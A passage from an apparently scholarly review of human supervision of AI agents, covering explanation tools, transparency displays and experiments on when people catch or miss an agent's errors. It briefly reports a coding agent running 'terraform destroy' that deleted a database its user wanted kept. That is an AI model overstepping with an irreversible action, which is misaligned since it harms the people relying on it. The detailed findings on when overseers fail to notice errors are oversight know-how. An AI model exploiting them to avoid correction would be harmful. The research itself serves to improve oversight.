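When a program picks the clips, the supervisor cannot use them to follow up her own suspicions. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system that lets people ask for the behaviour they want to see. Users choose from drop-down menus to specify how a clip should begin and end and what should happen in between. In a highway simulator, for example, a user can ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4, and stays behind a car throughout. The system translates the request into temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events, and searches a library of recordings for matching clips. The menus for the highway simulator allow 30,000 different queries.

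People without training in logic could use it. In a test with 40 participants, about 90% chose the right answer on four of six questions about what a query meant or which query fitted a clip. Nearly all the errors came from confusing relations such as "behind" and "in front of", or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

In the more relevant experiment, 13 graduate students looked for a hidden fault. The researchers had combined two policies in one car. It drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, and then it tried to crash into other cars. The students first watched two examples of the fault and proposed a cause. Eight then used ASQ-IT to check it, and the other five used HIGHLIGHTS, which let them page through 40 videos in order of importance.

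In the end, four of the eight ASQ-IT users and one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users identified the exact trigger. With so few people, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. Between their first guesses and final answers, the HIGHLIGHTS users' average score fell from 2.0 to 1.4 points out of 3, while the ASQ-IT users' average rose from 1.0 to 1.9. Three HIGHLIGHTS users abandoned the right trigger for a broader one that was only partly correct.

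The recorded sessions suggest why. A student with ASQ-IT could ask for clips of the car above another car in lane 2, then for clips of it above a car in any other lane, and see whether the fault disappeared. HIGHLIGHTS users had to wait for a suitable clip to turn up. They also complained that the videos tended to show states close to crashes and not necessarily the event that had set off the dangerous driving. An importance score selects moments near a crash because the choice of action matters a great deal then, but a supervisor who wants to intervene in time needs to see what came before.

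Any summary also depends on what the recordings contain. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a language model write a short description of an agent's behaviour from 50 recorded episodes. People preferred these descriptions to HIGHLIGHTS videos and identified the agent at least as well from them. One description mentioned that an agent behaved inconsistently when obstacles were close together, a warning a supervisor could use. But if a fault appears in one episode out of 100, there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 episodes will contain it, and then neither clips nor text can reveal it.

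### Explaining failures and predicting actions

Other studies explain a particular action. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) worked with agents that learn to predict how their surroundings will change, and trained a second model to run the prediction backwards. If the user says what the agent should have done, this second model generates a picture of how the world would have had to look for the agent to do it. For example, if the agent walks past the stove, the picture might show the stove where the agent had learned to expect it.

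Seventy people watched videos of an agent failing to make coffee in a simple computer game because the researchers had removed, moved or blocked something. All of them also saw four snapshots, and 37 saw the generated pictures as well. Those 37 identified the cause of the failure 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others and about 6% expected from guessing. The pictures helped in all four scenarios and took no extra time. Participants identified the cause most often when an essential object was in the wrong place (86% with the pictures, 33% without) and least often when the missing object was not needed for the task (27% with, 3% without).

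This is a large improvement in diagnosis. Trust also went up, although the agent had failed in every scenario. One item in the questionnaire asked about wariness of "the tool", so some people may have been rating the helpful error report rather than the agent. If they were rating the agent, their trust in it increased after they learned how easily it failed.

Explanations written by a language model can also give plausible but false reasons for an agent's behaviour. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this by first approximating the agent's policy with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. A language model then put the tests that led to the current action into plain English. For comparison, the same model wrote explanations from examples of the agent's past behaviour, without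 the tree.

The agents worked in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. Some cleared rubble as soon as they found it, and others explored every room first. In some situations, both strategies led to the same next step. For exploring agents in these situations, GPT-4 named the strategy correctly in 18 of 20 cases when given the decision tree and in none of 20 when given only the examples. When it was wrong, it tended to assume that the agent was trying to rescue people, as a sensible agent on a rescue mission would. This kind of mistake is bad for a supervisor looking for departures from sensible behaviour, because the explanation gives a sensible reason instead of the agent's actual one.

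Twenty-nine people then predicted an agent's next action, first without an explanation and again after reading one. The odds of a correct prediction were four times as high with the tree-based explanation as with none, and 14 times as high as with the example-based explanation. These ratios imply that the example-based explanation cut the odds to roughly a quarter of those with no explanation, although that comparison needs its own statistical test. Participants nevertheless showed no significant preference for the tree-based explanations over the example-based ones. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation did not match the agent's strategy but still rated it just as highly, because it could have been true of another agent.

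Zhang and colleagues also asked participants to mark false statements and faulty reasoning, and found no significant relation between what people marked and what was actually wrong. They conclude that people cannot reliably detect invented content, but the data are too imprecise to establish this. The odds ratio was 1.62, with a standard error compatible with values from about 0.26 to 10, so people may have been good at spotting errors or may have been more likely to mark correct content. Invented content did not significantly reduce the accuracy of predictions. Some false details, such as a wrong remark about a room the agent will not enter, probably don't make predictions worse.

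### Why good predictions do not guarantee good interventions

Researchers often test explanations by asking people to predict what an agent will do, because the question has a correct answer and the test needs no live agent. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 90 people made such predictions. They did better with explanations that linked the agent's current action to a later one it made possible than with two simpler kinds of explanation. Similarly, in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered questions about how several agents coordinated their tasks, and the paper's summaries helped them more than a baseline did.

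*Mirror Eyes* (2025), a study of how quickly people stop a robot, points out that to stop a mistake, an observer must first interpret what the robot is doing or intends to do, and then recognise that it does not fit the goal. Someone who is good at predicting a robot's behaviour can still be poor at recognising its mistakes.

One supervisor can even predict an agent's actions more accurately than another and still be worse at intervening. Suppose an agent acts correctly in 95 of 100 situations. Anna always predicts the correct action, so she is right 95% of the time but misses all five errors. Ben foresees four of the five errors, but also expects errors in ten situations where the agent acts correctly, so he is right only 89% of the time. If both intervene whenever they expect an error, and a missed error again does ten times as much harm as a needless intervention, Anna's supervision results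 in 50 units of harm and Ben's in 20. An explanation that taught supervisors like Ben what a competent agent normally does would make them predict like Anna, which would raise their prediction scores but make their supervision worse.

Researchers could avoid the problem by testing predictions separately for situations where the agent errs and where it does not. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. Its 270 participants studied agents that had to reach a goal without hitting anything while an attacker interfered with the agents' actions. Only some agents had a safety mechanism. The explanations showed the agent's strategy as a diagram, its estimates of reward and risk, or both. Participants said what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

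With the diagram and risk estimates combined, participants answered 77% of the questions correctly for the protected agents but only 60% for the unprotected ones, so they understood less about the agents that most needed a supervisor. Adding the risk estimates didn't change the score for the unprotected agents, which was also 60% with the diagram alone. The diagrams were rough approximations that matched what the protected agents did in only about a third of the steps.

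The diagnosis studies have a different gap, because the students who used ASQ-IT knew that the car had a fault and the people who watched the coffee-making agent knew that it had failed. A supervisor must first suspect that something is wrong, often while the agent appears to be doing fine. Every coffee scenario contained a failure, so people never saw a correct performance they could reject, and we cannot calculate N or d′ from their answers.

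A correct diagnosis could still improve later supervision. Someone who knows that the car goes wrong in lane 2 above another car can take over each time it gets there. A student with a partial answer, such as blaming every position above another car in any lane, would catch all the faults but also interrupt a lot of good driving. The experiment could have measured these effects by having the same students supervise the same car after their investigation.

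### Studies that record actual takeovers

Robotics researchers record real takeovers, often to train robots on the corrections. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots through about 2,000 attempts at three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, partly because they had been told to intervene if it was failing or progressing too slowly. A stalled robot is also easy to notice, whereas many serious errors, such as deleting a database, look like smooth progress. The supervisors' own actions were often worse than those of the fully trained robot, which matters for the termination model because a takeover there is worthwhile only if the person does better than the agent over the next h steps.

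People in these studies can intervene very often. In *MILE* (2025), participants supervising a real robot intervened at a rate of around 30 to 40%. Intervening that often comes close to sharing the job with the agent, so the results may not apply well to an agent that needs help once a day.

Some of the systems show people what the robot is about to do. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), five students watched an agent's predicted path on a screen and were told to take over only if the path looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted. All five learned to use the display before the main experiment. There was no similar group without the display, so the study can't show whether it improved their interventions. *Mirror Eyes* made such a comparison with 33 people who told a robot to stop when it made a mistake. They took 9.5 seconds on average when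 the robot's eyes carried an explanatory display and 10.3 seconds when they saw only the eyes. These times cover only cases where the robot was mistaken, so they don't show whether the display also led to needless stops.

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined both kinds of intervention error under live supervision. Sixty people each watched a robot arm place 64 coloured shapes into matching holes, and could push the arm to a different hole at any time. The robot was on course to succeed in 75% of trials for some participants and 25% for others. The experimenters also varied the arm's path, which could be short and direct, exaggerated so that its target was obvious early on (they call this legible motion), or deliberately confusing. Legible motion serves partly as an explanation, because it reveals the robot's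 intention before the robot has carried it out.

People more often withheld necessary corrections from the incompetent robot (p < 0.0001) and more often made needless corrections to the competent one (p = 0.017). The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust the competent robot too much and miss its errors, and would correct the incompetent one needlessly. People were also more sensitive to poor behaviour by the competent robot, both when its motion was legible and when it was merely direct. The main findings on missed and needless corrections concern the robot's competence, not its legibility.

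People therefore had a higher criterion for intervening with the robot that needed more correction. They should have been more willing to intervene when three quarters of the trials were heading for failure than when one quarter were, according to the formula for the best criterion. Effort may explain part of this, since the incompetent robot needed a physical push in 48 of the 64 trials. The participants also believed that the robot was learning from their corrections, although it was following a fixed script, and some may have given up when it didn't improve.

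## Displaying an agent's reasons while it works

A robot arm can reveal its intention by the path it takes, but most agents have to show their reasons on a screen. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call a display more transparent the more it shows of the agent's goals, reasoning and expected outcomes. A transparent display accompanies every decision, so the supervisor does not have to remember from a policy summary when the agent tends to fail. But she must read the display and compare it with something else she knows, often within seconds.

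### Three levels of transparency

Many of these displays follow a model that researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014, known as situation awareness-based agent transparency, or SAT. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, summarise the model's three levels:

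- Level 1 shows the agent's goals, its intentions and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 shows the reasoning behind the proposal.
- Level 3 shows the outcomes the agent expects if the action goes ahead, and how uncertain they are.

Each level usually adds information to the ones below it. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes a display for a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. Level 1 showed the robot's current resources, Level 2 its priorities while following the squad, and Level 3 how following those priorities would later affect its resources.

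Grigorev's coding agent supplied the first two levels when it announced "terraform destroy" and explained that Terraform had created the resources. A Level 3 display would have listed what the command was about to delete, including the course platform's database, which Grigorev knew he wanted to keep.

Bhaskara, who reviewed early experiments for Australia's defence science agency, noted that the highest level of transparency did not always produce the best outcome.

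### One mission with the vehicle aid

Psychologists at the University of Western Australia have tested such displays in a series of experiments on managing uninhabited vehicles. In each mission, a participant decides which of two vehicles to send to a search area. A decision aid, the Recommender, recommends one vehicle as Plan A and lists the other as Plan B. Choosing Plan B rejects the aid's recommendation, so it counts as an intervention.

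Each vehicle has three scores, for travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover it. Lower scores are better, and percentages on the screen show how much each score counts. Symbols on a map mark conditions such as thunderstorms. Each symbol shows which score it changes and by how much, but it affects a vehicle only if it lies on that vehicle's path.

Suppose that travel time counts for 80% and the other two scores for 10% each. A ground vehicle would take 52 minutes. An aircraft would take 54 minutes, including 14 added by a thunderstorm on its path, so the ground vehicle is the better choice. The Recommender accounts for the storm but adds only 10 minutes. Gegoff and colleagues give this mistake as an example; the other figures here are hypothetical. The Recommender therefore estimates 50 minutes for the aircraft and proposes the aircraft as Plan A.

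With low transparency (roughly Level 1), a table shows the weight the Recommender gives each score. The supervisor has to add 14 to 40 herself and compare the result with 52. With high transparency (all three levels), the table also marks which vehicle the Recommender rates better on each score, and bar graphs show its calculations. The aircraft's bar reads 50, with a storm symbol and the number 10 above it, and a green border marks the aircraft as the better of the two.

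An attentive supervisor could catch the mistake by comparing the 10 on the graph with the 14 on the map. If the Recommender had not accounted for the storm at all, the symbol would be missing from the graph and the bar would show 40.

She would then have to work out whether the faulty sum matters. If the ground vehicle needed 60 minutes, the aircraft would still be the right choice. The experimenters included harmless errors like this in 10% of the missions where the advice was correct, so that people would not switch to Plan B as soon as they noticed anything wrong.

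In both conditions, the map contains everything the supervisor needs to find the right answer. High transparency also shows her the aid's calculation. She can check it against the map, or she can skip the arithmetic and read off which bars are shorter. Reading off the bars makes her quick and accurate when the aid is right, but leads her to repeat its mistakes when it is wrong.

### More correct acceptances, but no more correct rejections

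In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students complete 200 missions, half with each display. The Recommender was right on 75% of missions, and the students had up to 25 seconds to decide.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
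| Criterion (c) | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Time to a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.41 | 2.60 |

(The published values of c have the opposite sign, because the experiment treats accepting advice as the positive response.)

At these rates, people would intervene about 28 times over 100 missions with low transparency and 25 times with high transparency. Nearly all of the difference comes from needless interventions, which fall from about 10 to 7. Missed errors stay at about 7.

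The intervention rate therefore fell for a good reason, but the size of the benefit depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a needless intervention. If a missed error is no worse, high transparency reduces the total harm by 23%. If it is ten times as bad, the reduction is only 8%, because missed errors cause most of the harm and are almost as frequent as before.

People could perhaps have used their greater sensitivity to catch more errors. Signal detection theory implies that if they had rejected correct advice as often as they did with low transparency, they would have rejected roughly 81% of the wrong advice rather than 73%. But their criterion rose. The 81% estimate may be too optimistic, because people may have mostly been reading the answer off the graph. In that case, they had not become better at finding the aid's mistakes, and a lower criterion would have helped them less.

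Results from the practice missions also suggest that wrong advice misled people. Before using the aid, participants completed 20 missions alone and chose correctly about 83% of the time. With the aid, they did better when its advice was right and about ten percentage points worse when it was wrong. The missions with wrong advice may have been harder, but participants had the least experience during the practice missions.

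Gegoff and colleagues had 193 participants each complete 120 missions with an aid that was right on either 65% or 90% of them. Some participants saw the high-transparency display, and others saw a medium-transparency one that gave the aid's final scores without the steps behind them. An acceptance counted as correct only if the participant chose Plan A when it was right and also said correctly whether the aid's information was accurate.

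High transparency raised correct acceptances from 88% to 94% and cut the time taken to make correct decisions from 18 seconds to 13.5. The gain was larger with the less reliable aid, because people with the medium-transparency display had accepted less of that aid's good advice.

But transparency again made no measurable difference to how often people rejected wrong advice. With the 90% reliable aid, people rejected 65% of wrong recommendations when they saw the full calculation and 67% when they saw only the final scores. People who saw the full calculation with the less reliable aid rejected 76%. They may have inspected the graph more closely because they had learned to expect mistakes. Each participant with the more reliable aid saw at most 12 wrong recommendations, though, so these percentages are imprecise.

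A transparent display can also discourage people from checking an agent's advice. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that people verified the aid's advice less often when transparency was higher, and that accuracy did not improve. In experiments with RoboLeader, a simulated agent that advised on convoy routes, some additional information made supervisors less critical of the agent's advice.

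### Letting people ask for reasons

If people skim explanations that are always on the screen, they might pay more attention to ones they ask for, since they presumably expect those to be useful. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* with two experiments, each with 150 missions and an aid that was right 80% of the time.

In the first experiment, 73 students looked at each mission for six seconds and rated its difficulty before the advice appeared. In 50 missions they then chose between low and high transparency, and in the other 100 the computer chose for them. In the second experiment, 88 students completed 50 missions with low transparency, 50 with high transparency, and 50 in which they started with low transparency and could click for more.

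Participants chose high transparency on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. The high-transparency display took no extra time to appear and didn't clutter the screen much, yet 33 of the 161 participants never chose it. In an earlier experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues cite, people requested explanations more often, on 68% of trials.

People mostly asked for the full display on missions they found difficult. In the first experiment, they had rated the missions where they chose it 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, and the others 3.9. They paid little attention to the stakes. A wrong choice on a high-risk mission would cost them more of their bonus, but they requested the full display on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A supervisor should check more carefully when a missed error would do more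 harm, even if the decision looks easy, as Grigorev's decision to allow the destroy command did.

Being able to choose the display did not make people more accurate than having either one all the time. In the first experiment, they accepted correct advice on 88% of missions with low transparency, 92% with high and 91% when they could choose. How often they rejected wrong advice did not differ significantly in either experiment. It is unclear whether the high-transparency display helped on the missions where people asked for it, because those missions were also harder.

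In the two new experiments, high transparency did not significantly improve sensitivity even when everyone received it, although it had done so in the group's earlier work. Tatasciore and colleagues therefore pooled these experiments with four earlier ones that used the same or a very similar task. Across all six, high transparency improved sensitivity. People accepted more correct advice, made correct decisions faster, found the work less demanding and trusted the aid more. They did not reject more wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the aid in general.

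The pooled result is the best evidence from this task, partly because it includes the two experiments that showed no clear benefit. It also suggests that the lack of improvement in correct rejections was not a chance result from one small sample. However, all six experiments used one kind of task, in which the explanation consists of numbers that people can check against a map.

### Why the reviews disagree

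Reviews of a wider range of tasks disagree about whether transparency helps. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them military, and reported whether each outcome improved, worsened or stayed the same. The overall trend favoured transparency, and they considered it promising where people respond to an agent's proposals or supervise agents. They did not extend that conclusion to people who only monitor.

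In *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) statistically combined results from multiple studies and found that transparency had a benefit. Pharmer and colleagues, who include Wickens, say the meta-analysis found that transparency improved accuracy and speed and also increased dependence on automation. They describe the gain in accuracy as large in one passage and small to medium in another, so their account leaves it unclear how much transparency helped.

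Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, instead compared only experiments that had changed their displays in similar ways, for example by showing or omitting a particular type of information. Of the 46 experiments that met the criteria, 30 measured task performance, and ten of these were similar enough to combine in the main example. According to the summary in Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, these experiments are not enough to conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

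The meta-analyses disagree partly because they combine different evidence. Rajabiyazdi says the analysis by Sargent and colleagues includes 81 studies but does not specify a basis for comparing them. According to Pharmer and colleagues, the analysis covered displays of raw data, confidence scores and instructions about algorithms. Averaging over a large, mixed collection is more precise but combines very different things. Selecting studies more narrowly makes the comparison fairer but leaves less data.

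Rajabiyazdi also used a random-effects model, which allows the true benefit to differ from one experiment to the next. This is reasonable for such varied tasks, but it usually makes the average less certain. The ten experiments did not establish an average improvement, but there may still be one. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more easily.

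Even identical changes in behaviour can produce opposite changes in accuracy. If the aid is right with probability r, the share of correct decisions is

accuracy = r × A + (1 − r) × R,

where A is the share of correct advice that people accept and R is the share of wrong advice that they reject. Suppose a display raises A by 5 percentage points and lowers R by 10. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, accuracy rises by 3.5 points. With one that is right 60% of the time, it falls by 1 point. A meta-analysis that combined only the accuracy figures would treat these as conflicting results, although people had responded to the display in the same way.

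A positive average effect would not show whether transparency helps supervisors catch errors. The pooled vehicle experiments provide more direct evidence because correct rejections were reported separately, and these showed no improvement.

### Reasons, confidence scores and instructions

A display can also show supervisors how likely the aid is to be right without explaining its advice. In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, 67 of the 131 participants saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned beforehand that these labels meant 90% and 60% confident, and the advice was correct at those rates.

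Overall, people who saw the confidence labels made no better decisions than people who didn't, but the labels did affect how they responded to advice. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they rejected 74% of its wrong advice, compared with 64% when it was highly confident. They also accepted less of its correct advice (87% against 91%) and took longer. Their ability to tell wrong advice from correct advice (sensitivity) hardly differed between the two labels (1.87 and 1.80), but their bias toward accepting advice (c) was weaker when the aid was somewhat confident (0.23) than when it was highly confident (0.53).

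Moving the criterion is the right response to an accurate confidence score, because errors are less likely when confidence is high. But people seem to have moved it too little. The odds that the advice was correct were 9 to 1 when confidence was high and 1.5 to 1 when it was lower, a sixfold difference. The formula for the best criterion gives a difference in c of about ln(6) / 1.83, or 0.98, if mistakes had the same consequences at both confidence levels. The actual difference was 0.30. These figures are rough, since each person saw only ten wrong recommendations with high confidence.

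The aid's low confidence does not seem to have prompted people to study its calculations, although Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped it would. When the aid was only somewhat confident, people rejected 74% of its wrong advice with low transparency and 75% with high transparency. They apparently became more cautious without getting much better at finding the aid's mistakes.

Confidence scores can be more useful when they separate good advice from bad more sharply. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment on aircraft icing in which advice was correct 89% of the time when confidence was high and only 25% when it was low. Pilots who saw these scores followed wrong advice less often, but some rejected all low-confidence advice, including correct advice.

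Confidence scores had no detectable benefit in the ship-steering experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, where they understated how much the aid's accuracy varied with difficulty. The aid was always right on the easiest problems but displayed a confidence of only 75 to 80%. On the hardest ones, it was right 59% of the time and displayed 65 to 69%. Participants followed its advice less on the harder problems whether or not they saw the scores, probably because feedback had taught them that the aid made more mistakes there.

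Pharmer and colleagues also examined instructions given before the task. Participants had learned a navigation rule that usually favours turning right, to pass behind the other ship, and they were reluctant to follow the aid when it advised turning left. In the first experiment, the researchers told 72 students that the aid considered this rule along with safety and efficiency. The students followed correct advice to turn left 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers.

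This kind of instruction is appealing because participants don't have to read anything during the task. Without it, they might also assume that an aid advising a left turn had ignored the rule. But the evidence is weak. The earlier experiment had different participants and an aid that did not use the rule, so the improvement could come from the new algorithm as well as from the instructions. The paper also contradicts itself, reporting first that the ships passed each other at safer distances and later that safety had not improved.

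Although compliance was higher, participants in the same experiment barely distinguished good advice from bad. They followed 72% of the correct advice to turn and 68% of the wrong advice. A rough calculation from these averages gives a d′ of about 0.1. A supervisor can know which factors an aid considers without knowing whether it has weighed them correctly in a particular case.

### Attention, practice and time pressure

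People need enough attention and practice to benefit from a display of reasons. Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) mention unpublished data in which transparency improved accuracy more for people with greater attentional control, the ability to concentrate on relevant information and ignore the rest. To find the thunderstorm error, a supervisor must pick out one number on the graph and one on the map, while most of the information on the screen supports the aid's proposal.

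Practice seems to matter too. In the second self-selection experiment, high transparency was not associated with greater sensitivity among people who saw the displays in their first 50 missions, but it was among those who saw them in the last 50 (p = 0.03). Short experiments may therefore underestimate how much a good display helps a trained supervisor. They may also miss the opposite problem, that supervisors stop checking a graph they have seen many times.

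Time pressure reduces accuracy whatever the display. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024), Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds per mission. People used the aid less accurately when they had only 12 seconds. High transparency improved accuracy overall but did not offset that loss. The group found a similar result in another experiment with people doing a second task at the same time.

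Higher stakes may encourage checking, but the results conflict. Loft and colleagues found that people rejected more wrong advice when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. The 2025 experiment used the same kind of incentive but found no such effect. In both experiments, people risked losing part of a bonus, which is a weak substitute for losing a vehicle or a database.

Tatasciore and Loft tried a more direct approach in *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025). When participants' trust in the aid was inappropriate, they received feedback reminding them to take their time and check the display carefully. This reminder could help someone who can see the aid's calculation but is not comparing it with the map. It could also just make people more suspicious of all advice.

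### Choosing a plan and stopping an agent in motion

The vehicle task resembles supervising a coding agent that presents a plan and waits for approval. In both cases, the supervisor sees a proposal and some reasons for it, and can reject it before anything happens. The results probably apply best to this kind of supervision, provided that the supervisor has an independent source of information, like the map the participants had.

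Stopping an agent that is already working differs from choosing between Plan A and Plan B. As with the paused driving scenes, participants knew it was time to decide when each new mission appeared, and running out of time counted as a mistake. But a working agent carries on if its supervisor does nothing. Participants also had a ready alternative, since Plan B was right whenever Plan A was wrong. Someone who halts an agent halfway through moving a database may not know what to do next, and the half-finished move may itself cause damage.

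The experiments also gave people frequent practice at catching errors. In the 2024 and 2025 versions, the advice was wrong on 20 to 25% of missions, and participants learned after every mission whether they had chosen correctly. Supervisors of real agents may wait weeks for a serious error and never learn about the ones they missed. They will therefore probably miss a larger share of errors than the participants did, as people do when they search for rare targets.

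Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that experts often supervise automation and step in when necessary, rather than responding to isolated proposals. They cite studies of experts in realistic settings, such as driving and nuclear plant control, that have generally supported transparency. For example, Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) tested transparency in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear power plant rather than a single decision.

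Tatasciore and colleagues conclude from that work that designers can easily make a single automated component transparent, but that making a whole work system transparent may change people's roles and how they divide their tasks, with unexpected effects on performance. Rajabiyazdi cites the same research as an example of conflicting results, in which participants' trust was better calibrated but their performance was worst when the display disclosed information about more capable automation.

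Decision times from the vehicle task do not show how soon people would stop an agent that is already acting, because nothing moved until the participant chose and the published times include only correct decisions. Participants could spend 11 seconds comparing a graph with a map without causing harm, but a working agent could finish deleting a file in that time. Measuring how people react to events in running systems therefore requires separate experiments.

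## When more explanation makes supervisors less critical

In the vehicle-management experiments, a fuller display hardly changed how much wrong advice people rejected. Explanations had larger effects in the experiments with RoboLeader, a simulated agent that advised on convoy routes. A short reason helped people catch the agent's errors, but adding one more detail removed much of the benefit. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two of the RoboLeader experiments in full.

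### Supervising a convoy

Each participant guided a convoy of a crewed vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle and a drone through a simulated city. Icons on a map marked possible hazards on the planned route, such as fog, heavy traffic or a roadside bomb. When the convoy approached one, RoboLeader proposed a detour. The participant either accepted it or kept the convoy on its original route, which counts as an intervention.

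To catch a wrong proposal, participants had to remember their text messages from command. For example, if RoboLeader recommended a detour around fog shown on the map, but command had reported that the fog had cleared, the participant should reject the detour. Such messages were easy to miss because a new message arrived about every 30 seconds and some were meant for other units. Participants also had to look for threats on the vehicles' cameras and answer questions about what they had passed.

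RoboLeader made six proposals in each of three half-hour missions, and two of the six were wrong. Each participant saw one kind of message throughout:

- No reason: the message only recommended a change of route.
- Reason: the message also named the hazard, such as "Dense Fog".
- Dated reason: the message named the hazard and gave the age of the report about it, such as one hour.

Wright and colleagues expected the reason to reduce wrong acceptances and the date to increase them again, because too much information would overload people. Sixty people completed the first experiment, 20 with each kind of message. (Three others fell asleep during their sessions.)

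| First experiment | No reason | Reason | Dated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals accepted, of 6 | 3.25 (54%) | 1.14 (19%) | 2.65 (44%) |
| Correct proposals rejected, of 12 | 0.85 (7%) | 1.10 (9%) | 0.75 (6%) |
| Intervention rate | 20% | 33% | 23% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The d′ and c values are rough calculations from the published averages. People missed far fewer errors with a reason than without one (p = 0.001), but they missed more again when the reason included a date (p = 0.016). The differences in needless rejections could easily be due to chance. The reason therefore made people intervene more often, and the additional interventions were mostly justified.

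It is less clear whether the date made people worse at recognising errors or just more reluctant to intervene, because the army report gives two sets of figures for needless rejections. In the other set, people with a dated reason rejected only 3% of correct proposals, which would put their sensitivity (d′) at about 2.1 and their criterion (c) at about 0.9, compared with 2.3 and 0.3 for people with an undated reason. On those figures, the date barely affected sensitivity and mainly raised the criterion.

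Participants also differed widely from one another. Eight accepted all six wrong proposals, and six of those eight had seen no reasons. Seventeen accepted none, and 15 of those 17 had seen one of the two kinds of reason.

People rated their trust in RoboLeader lowest when they received an undated reason (54 on a scale from 12 to 84) and highest when the reason had a date (62). They supervised the agent best with the undated reason, but a designer who relied on trust ratings would have chosen the dated one.

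The experimenters told people in every condition that the detour was at least as safe as the original route. A needless detour would therefore have seemed fairly harmless, which may have encouraged people to accept wrong proposals. This can't explain the differences between the conditions, but people might be more careful if a wrong detour could lead the convoy into an ambush.

### More information about the surroundings

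In the first experiment, the map showed nothing about the proposed detour. In the second, another 60 people saw one hazard on the original route and two on the detour. RoboLeader's reasons were also longer, listing each hazard and its weight in the recommendation (high, medium or low). The dated version also gave the age of each report.

| Second experiment | No reason | Reason | Dated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
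| Wrong proposals accepted, of 6 | 1.00 (17%) | 0.90 (15%) | 1.50 (25%) |
| Correct proposals rejected, of 12 | 3.75 (31%) | 3.80 (32%) | 3.10 (26%) |
| Intervention rate | 49% | 49% | 42% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

In the second experiment, neither kind of reason significantly changed how many errors people missed. People again missed the most with a dated reason, but with 20 people in each group, the results are compatible with a dated reason causing anything from slightly fewer missed errors than an undated one to about 1.5 more out of six. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor rules out harm from the date.

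Even when given no reasons, people accepted far fewer wrong proposals than in the first experiment (17% against 54%). Wright and colleagues call this strong evidence that knowing more about the environment can reduce complacency. But needless rejections rose from 7% to 31%, and sensitivity hardly changed, which means people became much more willing to reject proposals without getting noticeably better at choosing which ones to reject.

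Rejecting proposals more readily can still be useful. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a needless rejection, harm per person falls from about 33 units to 14. However, this greater readiness to reject does not show that people checked the proposals more carefully.

Wright and colleagues acknowledge that the design may have pushed people towards rejection. Participants saw two hazards marked on the detour and only one on the original route, which gave them more reasons to reject the proposal than to accept it. The comparison between the experiments therefore does not isolate the effect of how much supervisors know. Wright's (2016) dissertation on the same experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, also reports that the added information led to more rejections, regardless of how much RoboLeader explained.

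Decisions took about 8 seconds in the first experiment and 11 to 13 in the second. People had 15 seconds to acknowledge each proposal, and the simulation then paused until they decided. If they hadn't acknowledged it in time, the convoy would have stayed on its original route. Doing nothing would therefore have rejected the agent's proposal, which isn't the case with most working agents.

### Did people stop checking, or did the information overwhelm them?

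People who received a dated reason might have missed errors because they had stopped comparing RoboLeader's proposals with the messages from command, or because they tried to compare them but could not make sense of everything on the screen. Wright and colleagues count every wrong acceptance as complacent behaviour, and *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* (2016) describes the same pattern as automation bias. These labels fit the definition used in the experiments, but a count of wrong acceptances cannot show which explanation is right.

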